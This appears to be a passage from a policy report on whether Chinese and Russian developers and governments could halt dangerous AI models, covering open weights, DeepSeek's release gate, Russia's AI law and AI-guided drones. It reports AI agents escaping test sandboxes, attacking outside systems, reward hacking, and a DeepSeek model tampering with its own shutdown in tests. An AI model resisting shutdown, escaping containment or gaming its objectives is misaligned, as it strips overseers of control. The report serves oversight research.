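In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. According to ZDNet Korea, the companies promised, among other things, to set up dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and strengthen data security. A safety team would be useful in an emergency, but setting one up doesn't commit a company to halting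 a model.

The text closely mirrors the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. At WAIC in 2025, companies reaffirmed the commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The new version was slightly longer and emphasized preventing frontier risks marginally more. DeepSeek was not among the signatories.

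The Seoul commitments included something close to a promise to stop. Companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. Labenz reports that the Chinese signatories had never published one by the summer of 2026, and the promise cannot take effect without a threshold.

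Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials have settled on a division of labour in which the government sets standards, and a company that published its own would be overstepping. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* supports this, finding that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. If so, a company's silence about safety is weaker evidence of neglect in China than in the United States. But Beijing's binding rules cover public services and not training runs, where the ability to shut down matters most. Under this division of labour, a company that does only what the rules require has no reason to prepare to halt a training run.

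### What companies have published

Concordia reviewed 13 leading Chinese developers in its 2025 survey. Nine had published technical reports, and three of those gave specific safety results. None gave results on loss of control or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Disclosure seems to have improved since then, as Labenz found that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations.

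The record looks worse when counted by model. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. Testing after launch is a particular problem for open-weight models, because users have already downloaded them by then.

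The 3.6% figure probably overstates the problem, because so many releases must include a lot of minor variants and the companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American developers. A more informative, narrower finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

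According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, adversarial testing and content screening. In June 2026 its Qwen team concluded that prolonged training towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI named the same behaviour as a main cause of its agents' breakout in July. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and Moonshot has curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. A staged release is relevant to shutdown because it gives a developer time to hold back the weights if early users find a problem.

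Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai appear not to have published a procedure for halting a training run or a plan for withdrawing a model after release. DeepSeek published a release policy in December 2026, but the press accounts of it describe no procedure for stopping training.

Incidents inside the companies are also hard to follow. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Colville read the companies' technical papers and found agents that had exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that had crashed internal infrastructure. No company reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outsider's systems. That could mean Chinese agents have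 behaved better than OpenAI's, or that nobody has disclosed the worst cases. American law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents.

Z.ai's experience suggests that a company does not fully control how open it is. It kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says future findings will go through state databases.

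### How outsiders grade the models

Independent assessors place Chinese models behind the leading American ones on safety. Concordia's risk monitor plots safety against capability for 47 frontier models, in Chinese and English. Its ranking agrees with that of Adam Gleave of the American research group FAR.AI, who tests how easily people can break a model's safeguards. Gleave finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. Labenz notes that most of the difference between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which an evaluation found to be a few months behind the leaders in ability and much further behind in safety.

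Most of these grades measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which has little to do with whether anyone can turn it off. Concordia's monitor scores loss of control separately. According to the headline of its report on the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety "stagnates".

The American firm Frontier Security reported Kimi K3's escape in August 2026 from a test environment that the UK AI Security Institute had developed, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar breaches, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), so the problem is not unique to Chinese models. But Kimi K3 was already available for anyone to download, and Moonshot could not recall it.

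### Why open weights limit a shutdown

When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on machines the company controls, and those machines run the model each time a user sends a request. The company can cut off every user at once by refusing further requests.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it posts a set of files, usually under a licence that lets people copy and alter them. Users download the files and run them on their own or rented machines, which never need to contact the developer. Deleting the posted files later stops some new downloads, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was taken down after researchers found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

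A hosted service's safety filters run on the developer's servers, so people who download the model also go without them. In late November 2026, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to tamper with its own shutdown in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The developer cannot make people who have downloaded such a model install a later fix.

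Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how far a shutdown order might reach. Suppose people send a model 100 million requests a day. The developer's own service handles 60 million, Chinese cloud companies running downloaded copies handle 25 million, and foreign hosts handle 15 million.

| Action | Requests stopped | Requests still running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer closes its service | 60 million | 40 million |
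| Chinese cloud companies also remove the model | 85 million | 15 million |
| One in five displaced requests moves to a foreign copy | 68 million | 32 million |

In the last row, surviving copies have room for 17 million of the 85 million displaced requests, so use recovers to almost a third of its original level. If the developer had never published the weights, closing its service would have stopped all 100 million requests.

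For a real model, nobody can fill in this table accurately, because downloaded copies don't send back usage data. The share of requests is also a poor guide to the danger. Cutting a model's use by two-thirds helps if criminals are using it for fraud, but if the model itself is copying its weights and resisting control, even one surviving copy with enough compute may be an unacceptable danger.

### The Chinese case for worrying less

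Many Chinese officials and researchers think the problem posed by open models is smaller than Americans suppose. The largest have around a trillion parameters, so hardly anyone can run one on a laptop. Most people use them through a business, which China regulates. Labenz says content does disappear from the Chinese internet, and he thinks Beijing could plausibly pressure cloud companies, have a model removed from download sites, and find an unregistered operator by its electricity use.

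China's government licenses AI services and can pressure every large cloud company, so it has a better chance of suppressing a published model than any Western government. The case is weaker for smaller models, which need much less hardware, and nobody appears to have tried to suppress a model that businesses depended on.

The argument fails abroad, because Beijing has no such hold over foreign hosts. Roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face (those built by modifying another model) now have a Chinese base, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Some have government support, such as Singapore's Sea-Lion, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Rakuten AI 3.0 received Japanese public money and launched as the country's largest model, but people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3,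 according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. So even a foreign government that agreed to help withdraw a Chinese model would first have to work out which products contained it.

Beijing has so far accepted this. It allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. China benefits considerably from open models, which put its technology into workflows around the world while American companies keep even their older models closed. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could lead Beijing to reconsider. A policy change after such an incident would come too late to prevent the release of the model that caused it.

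### Inspection and defence

Open weights also have safety advantages. Startups, universities and governments can use systems they could not otherwise afford, and independent researchers can examine and stress-test them directly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. The Fudan researchers, for example, could run both models on their own machines without asking Meta or Alibaba for permission. Outside researchers are more likely to find resistance to shutdown if they can look inside the model than if they can only send it questions.

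The other argument is that open-weight models help with defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Nobody else can switch off a defender's own copy, so the defender does not depend on a provider that might refuse the request or withdraw the service, as Anthropic had to do a month earlier.

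A developer could get much of the inspection benefit of publishing a model by giving selected researchers full access before release. The defensive benefit is harder to replace, because a company under attack may need a model within hours and cannot wait for approval. But a developer cannot recall a model once it is published. The two benefits are reasons to give up the ability to recall some models, and the decision should depend on how dangerous each model is. DeepSeek now takes a similar view.

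### DeepSeek's gate before release

An open-weight developer can stop a model completely only before publishing it. DeepSeek once seemed uninterested in doing so. Transformer reported that the documentation released with DeepSeek's V3.2 model in December 2025 did not mention any safety tests. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle even for the most powerful models, according to Russian accounts quoted in Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

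On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of a policy on systemic risk, which makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek will now approve hosted use and the release of weights separately, so a model could be available on its website and remain closed to download. It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews describes three levels:

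| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, risk mitigation, tests without external safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

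The tests without external safeguards are the most valuable part, because they examine the model a downloader would have. DeepSeek will also have to state in each new model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. If it cannot show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

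One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that it can't easily publish because it beats every open rival at cyberattacks. If Moonshot then releases a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and can be released under standard procedures. This makes some sense, since a second, weaker model probably adds little harm. But if every company reasoned this way, the least cautious one would always set the limit. The strictest level may also rarely apply, because Chinese models usually trail the American leaders by some months, though a model can match them in one area and be behind in the rest.

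DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. The policy is only days old, so there is no record of a refusal. It is meant to manage risk over a model's whole life cycle, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, but the concrete measures in press accounts all concern release. Those measures would not cover an agent that escaped during training, before anyone had proposed releasing it.

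### Specification, money, tests and authority

Chinese researchers and companies have specified when to stop an AI model in more detail than how to stop it. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines and DeepSeek's levels give conditions for holding a model back, which is more than TC260 offers for its circuit breakers. Neither specifies which machines or credentials to cut off first, what evidence to preserve or how to restart.

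Money for AI safety work in China is scarce outside the state and the large companies. Independent safety groups have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, which estimates that Western donors give the field between $250 million and $600 million a year. Chinese charity law steers donations towards causes the state has approved, and another law limits foreign funding. The big state-backed institutions have budgets, but none works mainly on safety. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops its own models.

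The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua, CAICT and other bodies, and ChinaTalk found that it started without its own budget or staff. Outsiders cannot see what companies spend on shutdown. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less compute for safety testing. Rehearsing a shutdown, however, needs very little compute.

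Chinese researchers have done serious work on whether models copy themselves, deceive their evaluators or resist being stopped. They have tested shutdown procedures less, and no Chinese company is known to have published the results of a timed drill in shutting down a leading model. The Concordia result on DeepSeek is still encouraging in one respect, because a Chinese group published an unflattering finding about how a leading Chinese company's model behaves, on the behaviour that matters for shutdown.

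DeepSeek has gone furthest in assigning authority. Its ethics committee has at least seven members and must approve any L2 or L3 release of weights, and the teams that evaluate safety are separate from those that manage releases. A committee can sensibly decide on a planned release, but it is poorly suited to halting a training run at night. In that situation, a single engineer on duty needs permission to act, as California gives to refinery operators.

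A national standard could give the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines authority over the whole industry. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His two positions make him unusually well placed to turn the red lines into a standard. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, and a duty to suspend a dangerous training run would fit under either.

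## Russian rules, research and company practice

In a speech on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow, Vladimir Putin said AI agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were bypassing some restrictions or trying to. He wanted Russia to define the steps an agent may not take without human oversight, according to TASS, the state news agency.

Such limits are useful, but they are not a shutdown mechanism. A rule that a person must approve every large payment applies before the payment is made, and it works only if ordinary software enforces it or the agent respects it. Once an agent has got round the rule, someone has to find the agent and stop it. Press accounts of the speech mention no proposal for doing that.

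Vedomosti's *Каким Владимир Путин видит правовое регулирование сферы ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin also asked for legal rules on multi-agent systems, in which a conductor agent divides a task among other agents. Such a group is harder to stop than a single agent because the others may keep working after someone halts the conductor. A rule making one company answerable for the whole group would help, since that company would need to know which agents belonged to it.

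### Orders and suggestions

Russian media disagreed about how much of the speech was an order. RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026) has him ordering a new AI strategy, then quotes him as saying that he proposes one. The verbs in Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*, a list of his main points, and in the newspaper's other coverage separate the two more carefully:

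| Subject | Form | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from AI threats, without excessive bans | Order | Not specified |
| Nuclear plants to power AI | Order | Not specified |
| Limits on the authority of AI agents | Stated need | Not specified |
| Liability insurance for AI errors | Proposal | Digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance |
| Strategy to 2036 and a national action plan | Proposal | The presidential commission on AI |
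| Public-private partnerships to build data centres | Proposal | Not specified |

Even the first order counts as an order only because of the verb reporters chose. TASS quotes Putin as saying only that Russia needed to build effective protection. A firm instruction usually names who must carry it out and by when. In September, for example, he ordered the central collection of training data for Russian models and gave the government until 1 March 2027 to report on scientists' access to Russian AI programs, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*.

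A written order may still follow. After the 2025 conference, a list of presidential instructions appeared on 3 January 2026, according to a presentation on ib-bank.ru. If another list appears this winter, it should show whether anyone has been made responsible for limiting AI agents.

His suggestions can also have quick results. At the 2025 conference he complained that a 50-person government AI team lacked administrative power, and asked officials to consider a headquarters for the whole field, according to a translation by the blogger karlof1, *Moscow's Conference "Journey to the World of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Three months later he created the presidential commission. But he had asked for the headquarters to speed up the adoption of AI, which was already his priority, so suggestions to restrain AI may not have such quick results.

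The insurance proposal would cover both the developer of an AI system and the service that uses it. Kommersant reports that the industry should agree on rules and submit them to the government. Insurance pays for harm after it has happened, so it would contribute to shutdown only indirectly, for instance if insurers refused to cover an agent without a tested off-switch. The companies drafting the rules also have a financial interest in keeping their agents running.

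Putin's comments on bans are relevant to whether he would order an AI shutdown. He said that trying to block AI technologies was impossible, that embedding them in production could be irreversible, and that no administrative measure could now stop employees from using them. He was mainly talking about ordinary adoption, and he could believe all this and still switch off a dangerous model. But he also wants AI in every sector of the economy, and a halt would be more disruptive as more hospitals and factories come to depend on it.

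### The suspension duty that dropped out of the AI law

On 18 March 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law that would have created a general duty to stop dangerous AI systems. It was planned to take effect on 1 September 2027. Operators would have had to suspend an AI system immediately if they found a threat to life, health, state security, property or the environment, according to *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a guide by the law firm BGP Litigation. They would also have had to log incidents and appoint people responsible for safe operation. Federal agencies could have carried out unscheduled inspections in response to a serious threat and issued binding instructions to correct violations.

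The Russian duty was better in one respect than China's 2023 measures on generative AI, because a threat was enough to trigger it, whereas Chinese regulators can suspend a service under those measures only after a violation. But the trigger was very broad. Read literally, it covered any threat to property, including a delivery robot that might scratch a parked car, and operators would soon have learned to read the clause loosely. The guide mentions no duty to preserve evidence and no conditions for restarting. The duty also fell on operators of systems in use, so it probably would not have applied to a training run, and the draft generally excluded defence and state security.

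The draft also included a right to obtain some services without AI, in cases the government would specify. BGP Litigation warns that companies built around AI would need a backup way of working, at considerable cost. A bank with such a backup can switch off its AI and stay open, so this provision might have done as much to enable shutdown as the suspension duty.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted a very different text on 8 July. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Legislators had narrowed its scope from the whole AI market to large foundation models (general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters). They had also cut the provisions on trusted models and most of the detail on liability, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

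The new law gives a special status to "sovereign" and "national" models, which have Russian developers and can receive state support. Their developers must take security measures, set rules for operating the model, and keep enough documentation to judge whether it is safe to use. Pepeliaev Group lists no duty to suspend a model. These obligations start on 1 March 2027, and sl.legal notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

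The published objections concern the bill as a whole, so it is unclear whether anyone opposed the suspension duty itself. A presidential council on civil legislation criticised the original version, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anton Nemkin, a Duma member, said legislators had deliberately kept detail out of the law and that it was essential not to lose the global technology race, according to *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) in the government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The same article quotes Roman Mezentsev, an independent IT expert, who regretted the loss of risk categories, clear liability and a right to human review of AI decisions.

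A stopping rule could return, because the law leaves most of the detail to the government. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, promised to revisit the law's main provisions by the end of 2026, according to the State Duma's notice of its adoption. *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026) describes a separate bill on the safe use of AI that a working group of the upper house has prepared.

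The Ministry of Digital Development would be the natural body to write a new rule. In August it had a draft resolution ready to make it the single centre for AI safety, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). The ministry estimated the cost to businesses at almost 3 billion roubles and refused lobbyists' requests to exempt online marketplaces, so it is willing to impose some costs for safety. But experts supported including the marketplaces because shoppers often encounter harmful uses of AI there, which is a very different problem from a model that resists shutdown.

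### How much concerns content

The rewriting weakened the content controls less than the duty to suspend. To obtain sovereign or national status, a model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government has yet to define the procedure. According to *Punished for a Prompt*, an article in the independent science magazine T-invariant, the values listed in the March draft included patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Yury Brisov, a lawyer quoted in Kommersant, wondered how the FSB security service would measure a neural network's patriotism or mercy.

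T-invariant argues that the draft's central purpose was to control what people ask and what machines answer. This seems fair for much of the draft, though it understates the suspension duty and the rules on incidents. The adopted law mainly aims to support Russian developers, but its clearest test of a model's behaviour covers legality and values. A model could pass that test while ignoring an order to stop.

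Russian companies can already control content on their own services quickly, because most Russian models have an output filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden answers. Developers prefer filtering to retraining because the list of forbidden subjects changes often. T-invariant gives the example of Yandex's assistant Alice, which has information about a bestselling gay novel but usually refuses to discuss it.

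The filters show that providers can change a hosted service quickly when the state's demands change. But a filter only blocks an answer and leaves the model running.

The draft barred users from bypassing a model's built-in safety and control mechanisms. This would have helped protect an off-switch from sabotage, but it could also have made shutdown research harder. BGP Litigation points out that the draft did not define the limits of acceptable use. An independent researcher who tried to make a model disobey a shutdown command might have broken the rule, even though developers need to know whether such attempts succeed.

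### The strategy, the ethics code and technical standards

Russia's older AI documents are mostly about growth. Putin's decree of October 2019 approved the national strategy to 2030, which aimed to speed up development, support research and improve access to data and computing power. A second decree revised the strategy in February 2024 and added a definition of trusted AI as technology that meets safety standards and cannot harm people or the interests of the state. The definition includes no procedure for stopping a system that fails to meet it.

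The voluntary code of ethics, which leading companies signed in 2021, is more relevant to shutdown. Signatories should keep AI under human supervision and, where reasonable, allow people to cancel or prevent its socially and legally significant decisions. A clause on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, encourages developers to share information about threats from general-purpose "strong" AI and says that the state should control its use. By signing, the companies accepted the idea of state control over very advanced AI. But the code gives the state no means of exercising that control, and a company that ignores the code faces no legal penalty.

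Technical standards could supply the missing detail, as China expects its standard on agents to do. Russia has national standards for AI, including one from 2020 on ways of ensuring trust. But Alexander Tyulkanov, who works on AI standardisation in France, told Kommersant that the March draft did not rely on technical standards the way European law does. He considers this a weakness because specialists know best what the technology can do. Under the draft, the FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical security, would have set security requirements for trusted models in state systems and critical infrastructure. The final law has no category of trusted models.

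### Research on trusted AI

Russian work on AI safety is usually called trusted AI, and much of it grew out of software security. In 2024, three organisations founded a consortium on the security of AI technologies: a national centre for digital cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Because two of the three specialise in cryptography, the consortium probably started with attackers who steal data or corrupt a model.

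The Institute for System Programming has run a research centre for trusted AI since 2021, with state support. Its work includes defences against inputs designed to fool a model, detection of poisoned training data, and safer versions of widely used machine-learning software. The software work is somewhat relevant to shutdown, because an order to halt passes through ordinary software, which an attacker or a capable agent could exploit. Even with secure software, someone must still have written the order and have permission to give it.

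Researchers at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, have worked on recognising machine-written text and estimating when a model is unsure of its answer. A measure of uncertainty could help trigger a circuit breaker, but it would be a weak signal, since an agent can pursue a harmful plan with complete confidence.

Sberbank has published a catalogue of cybersecurity threats to AI systems, and its staff take part in the legal debate. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) analysed Russia's approach to AI regulation in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* while working at the bank. Yandex filters its models' output, as the Alice example shows. This does not show how either company would halt a training run, and it is not publicly clear how much either spends on controlling its most advanced models.

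The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes both companies, uses the slogan "controlled autonomy" for agents. Its representative Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, used the phrase at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). The Russian stand there presented GigaNetwork, a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate directly, as evidence that businesses were fully delegating financially significant tasks. An agent's owner can switch it off, but the other company's agent may already have acted on the deal, so the network's operator would need a way to freeze both sides.

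### Where Russian models come from

Vedomosti reports that Putin named Sberbank and Yandex as the companies that already have sovereign models. Regnum's *Наш ценностный код* (2026) states, without offering evidence, that Russian specialists develop and train their models themselves on domestic computing power.

The companies' own statements are more mixed. When Sberbank published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025, it said it had trained the model from scratch. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch, but had started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. T-Bank, another large Russian bank, also built its T-Pro models on Qwen. These statements are more specific than the political claims, though they are a year or more old and the companies may have changed their methods since.

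The history of the AI law also suggests that foreign weights matter to Russian developers. The March draft required Russian citizens and companies to carry out every stage of development in Russia, for both sovereign and national models. The final law keeps this requirement only for sovereign models. National models may use foreign components with an open licence (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). According to *Госдума России приняла закон*, a 2026 post on the programmers' site Linux.org.ru, these components can include the original model itself. Legislators would have had little reason to make this change if every model they wanted to support had been Russian from the start.

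This fits badly with part of Putin's speech. He cited research on subliminal learning, in which one language model passes its preferences through training data to another with a similar architecture. He concluded that a model trained on foreign values would quietly spread them. If he is right, a Russian model that starts from Alibaba's weights should worry him more than one that only learns from a foreign model's output.

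Where a model runs matters more for shutting it down than the nationality of its original developer. Sovereign and national models must both process requests in Russian-owned data centres on Russian territory, so Russian authorities could order the operator, the data centre or the electricity supplier to stop the model without asking anyone abroad. Alibaba, like the developer of any open-weight model, has no control over copies that others run.

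A model's origin affects how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. For example, a Russian company that downloads the DeepSeek model used in Concordia AI's shutdown tests gets it without the safeguards that made tampering rarer. The company can train the model further, but it did not choose the original training data and may not know what caused the behaviour. The developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training, so after an emergency it could in principle find the faulty stage and repeat it. The developer of a national model may be unable to do this, because that stage may have taken place abroad, for example at DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

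The largest gap is for companies that run a Chinese model on their own servers. The new law does not ban foreign models, and the specific safety duties that Pepeliaev Group describes apply to developers of sovereign and national models. A factory that downloads Kimi K3 and uses it unchanged therefore appears to have none of those duties, even though the model escaped from a test environment in August.

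From March 2027 the government will be able to restrict certain uses to sovereign or national models. That could reduce the number of unknown copies in state systems, but only slowly, because existing systems can keep their models until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. Private companies outside the restricted uses could keep using foreign models after that.

Russia's future data centres may be easier to switch off than today's scattered servers. Regnum reports that Putin wants them built quickly near existing power stations and sees nuclear energy as a national strength. The state corporation Rosatom runs Russia's nuclear plants, so the government could use it to cut power to a data centre that depended on one of them. This ability would be a by-product of energy policy, and cutting the power would shut down the data centre only if it had no other supply or if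 engineers also disabled its backup generators.

### What missing evidence would mean

There is little public evidence on Russian shutdown research, and English-language sources alone are a poor guide to it because serious work should leave traces in Russian. A research programme would probably produce papers or dissertations on controllable AI, entries in the state register of research projects, and grant reports from the Institute for System Programming or Skoltech. A government project to equip data centres with shutdown mechanisms might appear in procurement notices. Sberbank and Yandex would have to tell business customers how to suspend an agent, revoke its access and recover afterwards. Finding nothing in a thorough search of all these places would be fairly strong evidence against a large civilian programme.

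A lack of published work would be much weaker evidence about the security services. The head of the FSB sits on the presidential commission, and cryptographers helped to found the security consortium. Either body could have an unpublished plan for seizing control of a data centre, and secrecy would be sensible because an enemy could use the details. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep emergency procedures private. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for an absence of basic research, because testing whether a model resists shutdown requires no state secrets, and Chinese and American groups publish such results.

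Russia may have had less need for this research so far. If German Gref's estimates are right, Russian models are about a year behind American ones, so dangerous behaviour should usually appear abroad first, and Russian developers can read about it and copy the remedies. Russia is also short of computing power, so it has reason to use what it has to catch up. A lack of Russian research would therefore be weak evidence of whether the leadership would stop a model that frightened it.

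This reasoning applies only to Russia's own models, and it becomes less reassuring each month. Russian companies can already download Chinese models that are more advanced than any Russian one. Gref estimates that Russia's own models might match Kimi K3 by early 2027. A developer that waits for foreign remedies also depends on foreigners publishing them and on the remedies working on its own systems.

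### Russia on the four tests

The March draft's duty to suspend was the best-specified shutdown provision in any Russian document. It had a trigger and a responsible party but no method or rule for restarting, and legislators removed it. Putin's limits on agents may become more precise in the national action plan, but they concern permission to act, so stopping would need a separate rule.

Funding is the hardest to judge. The state is offering support to developers of favoured models and wants private partners for its data centres. The 3 billion roubles in the ministry's estimate are the cost to companies of complying with safety controls, not a budget for shutdown. Some of the money for trusted AI may pay for relevant work, but public descriptions of that research do not list it separately.

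It is unknown whether Sberbank or Yandex has ever rehearsed cutting off a leading model. A bank presumably practises for ordinary outages, but halting hundreds of agents that hold valid passwords is a different exercise. GigaNetwork would be a good place to rehearse this, because a drill there would have to include several companies' agents.

Russia's strongest point, like China's, is the government's authority. Russia has few large developers, and the state controls one of them, so the Kremlin could reach the people in charge of the main Russian models with two or three telephone calls. It could not reach the companies running downloaded Chinese models this way, and the new law does not appear to give anyone a complete list of those companies.

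## Military systems and human control

An army has less control over a weapon in flight than a company has over a model it hosts, because an enemy is trying to interfere. The order to abort usually travels by radio, and the enemy can jam it by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, which encryption does not prevent. Encryption does make it hard for the enemy to forge an abort order. The enemy can also try to trace the operator's transmissions and fire at their source.

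Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. Stopping is usually the safest choice for an AI agent in an office, but if a drone breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it simply by jamming its link. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the links to 60. If drones that lose contact abort, only 40 attack. If they carry on, all 100 attack, but an operator who sees a crowd of civilians at the target can call back only 40. A drone that needs no link is even harder to defeat because it has no signal to jam or detect, but nobody can call it back.

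Designers can limit such a drone in other ways, for example with a self-destruct timer, a boundary on its map or a short list of permitted targets. These measures reduce the damage it can do, but they do not let an operator call off an attack in response to new information after launch.

### How jamming changed the drones over Ukraine

Jamming disrupts satellite navigation and the operator's link to the drone, and Russian and Ukrainian designers have responded with software. Russia's V2U attack drone, in combat since February 2025, navigates by comparing live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming was so effective against GPS, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

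Many Ukrainian drones have a target lock function for the last seconds of flight. An operator marks the target, and the drone keeps following it if Russian jamming cuts the link, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator still chooses what to attack but cannot change that choice once the link is lost.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that chose its own final target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called Molniya, towards a particular petrol station. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then selected the point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians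 in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

The drone was one of about six aircraft, and Ukrainian air-defence officers detected no radio traffic from any of them. Investigators also found drones without remote-control antennas, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If the drone had no radio link, its operators could not have recalled it, and without live video they could not have known of a reason to do so.

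Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but some of it is easier to check. The computers in the wreckage had no encryption, so investigators could read which categories of object the software was trained to attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the modules. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of its kind. People chose the petrol station and launched the drone, and Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports Bondar's caution that the technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation.

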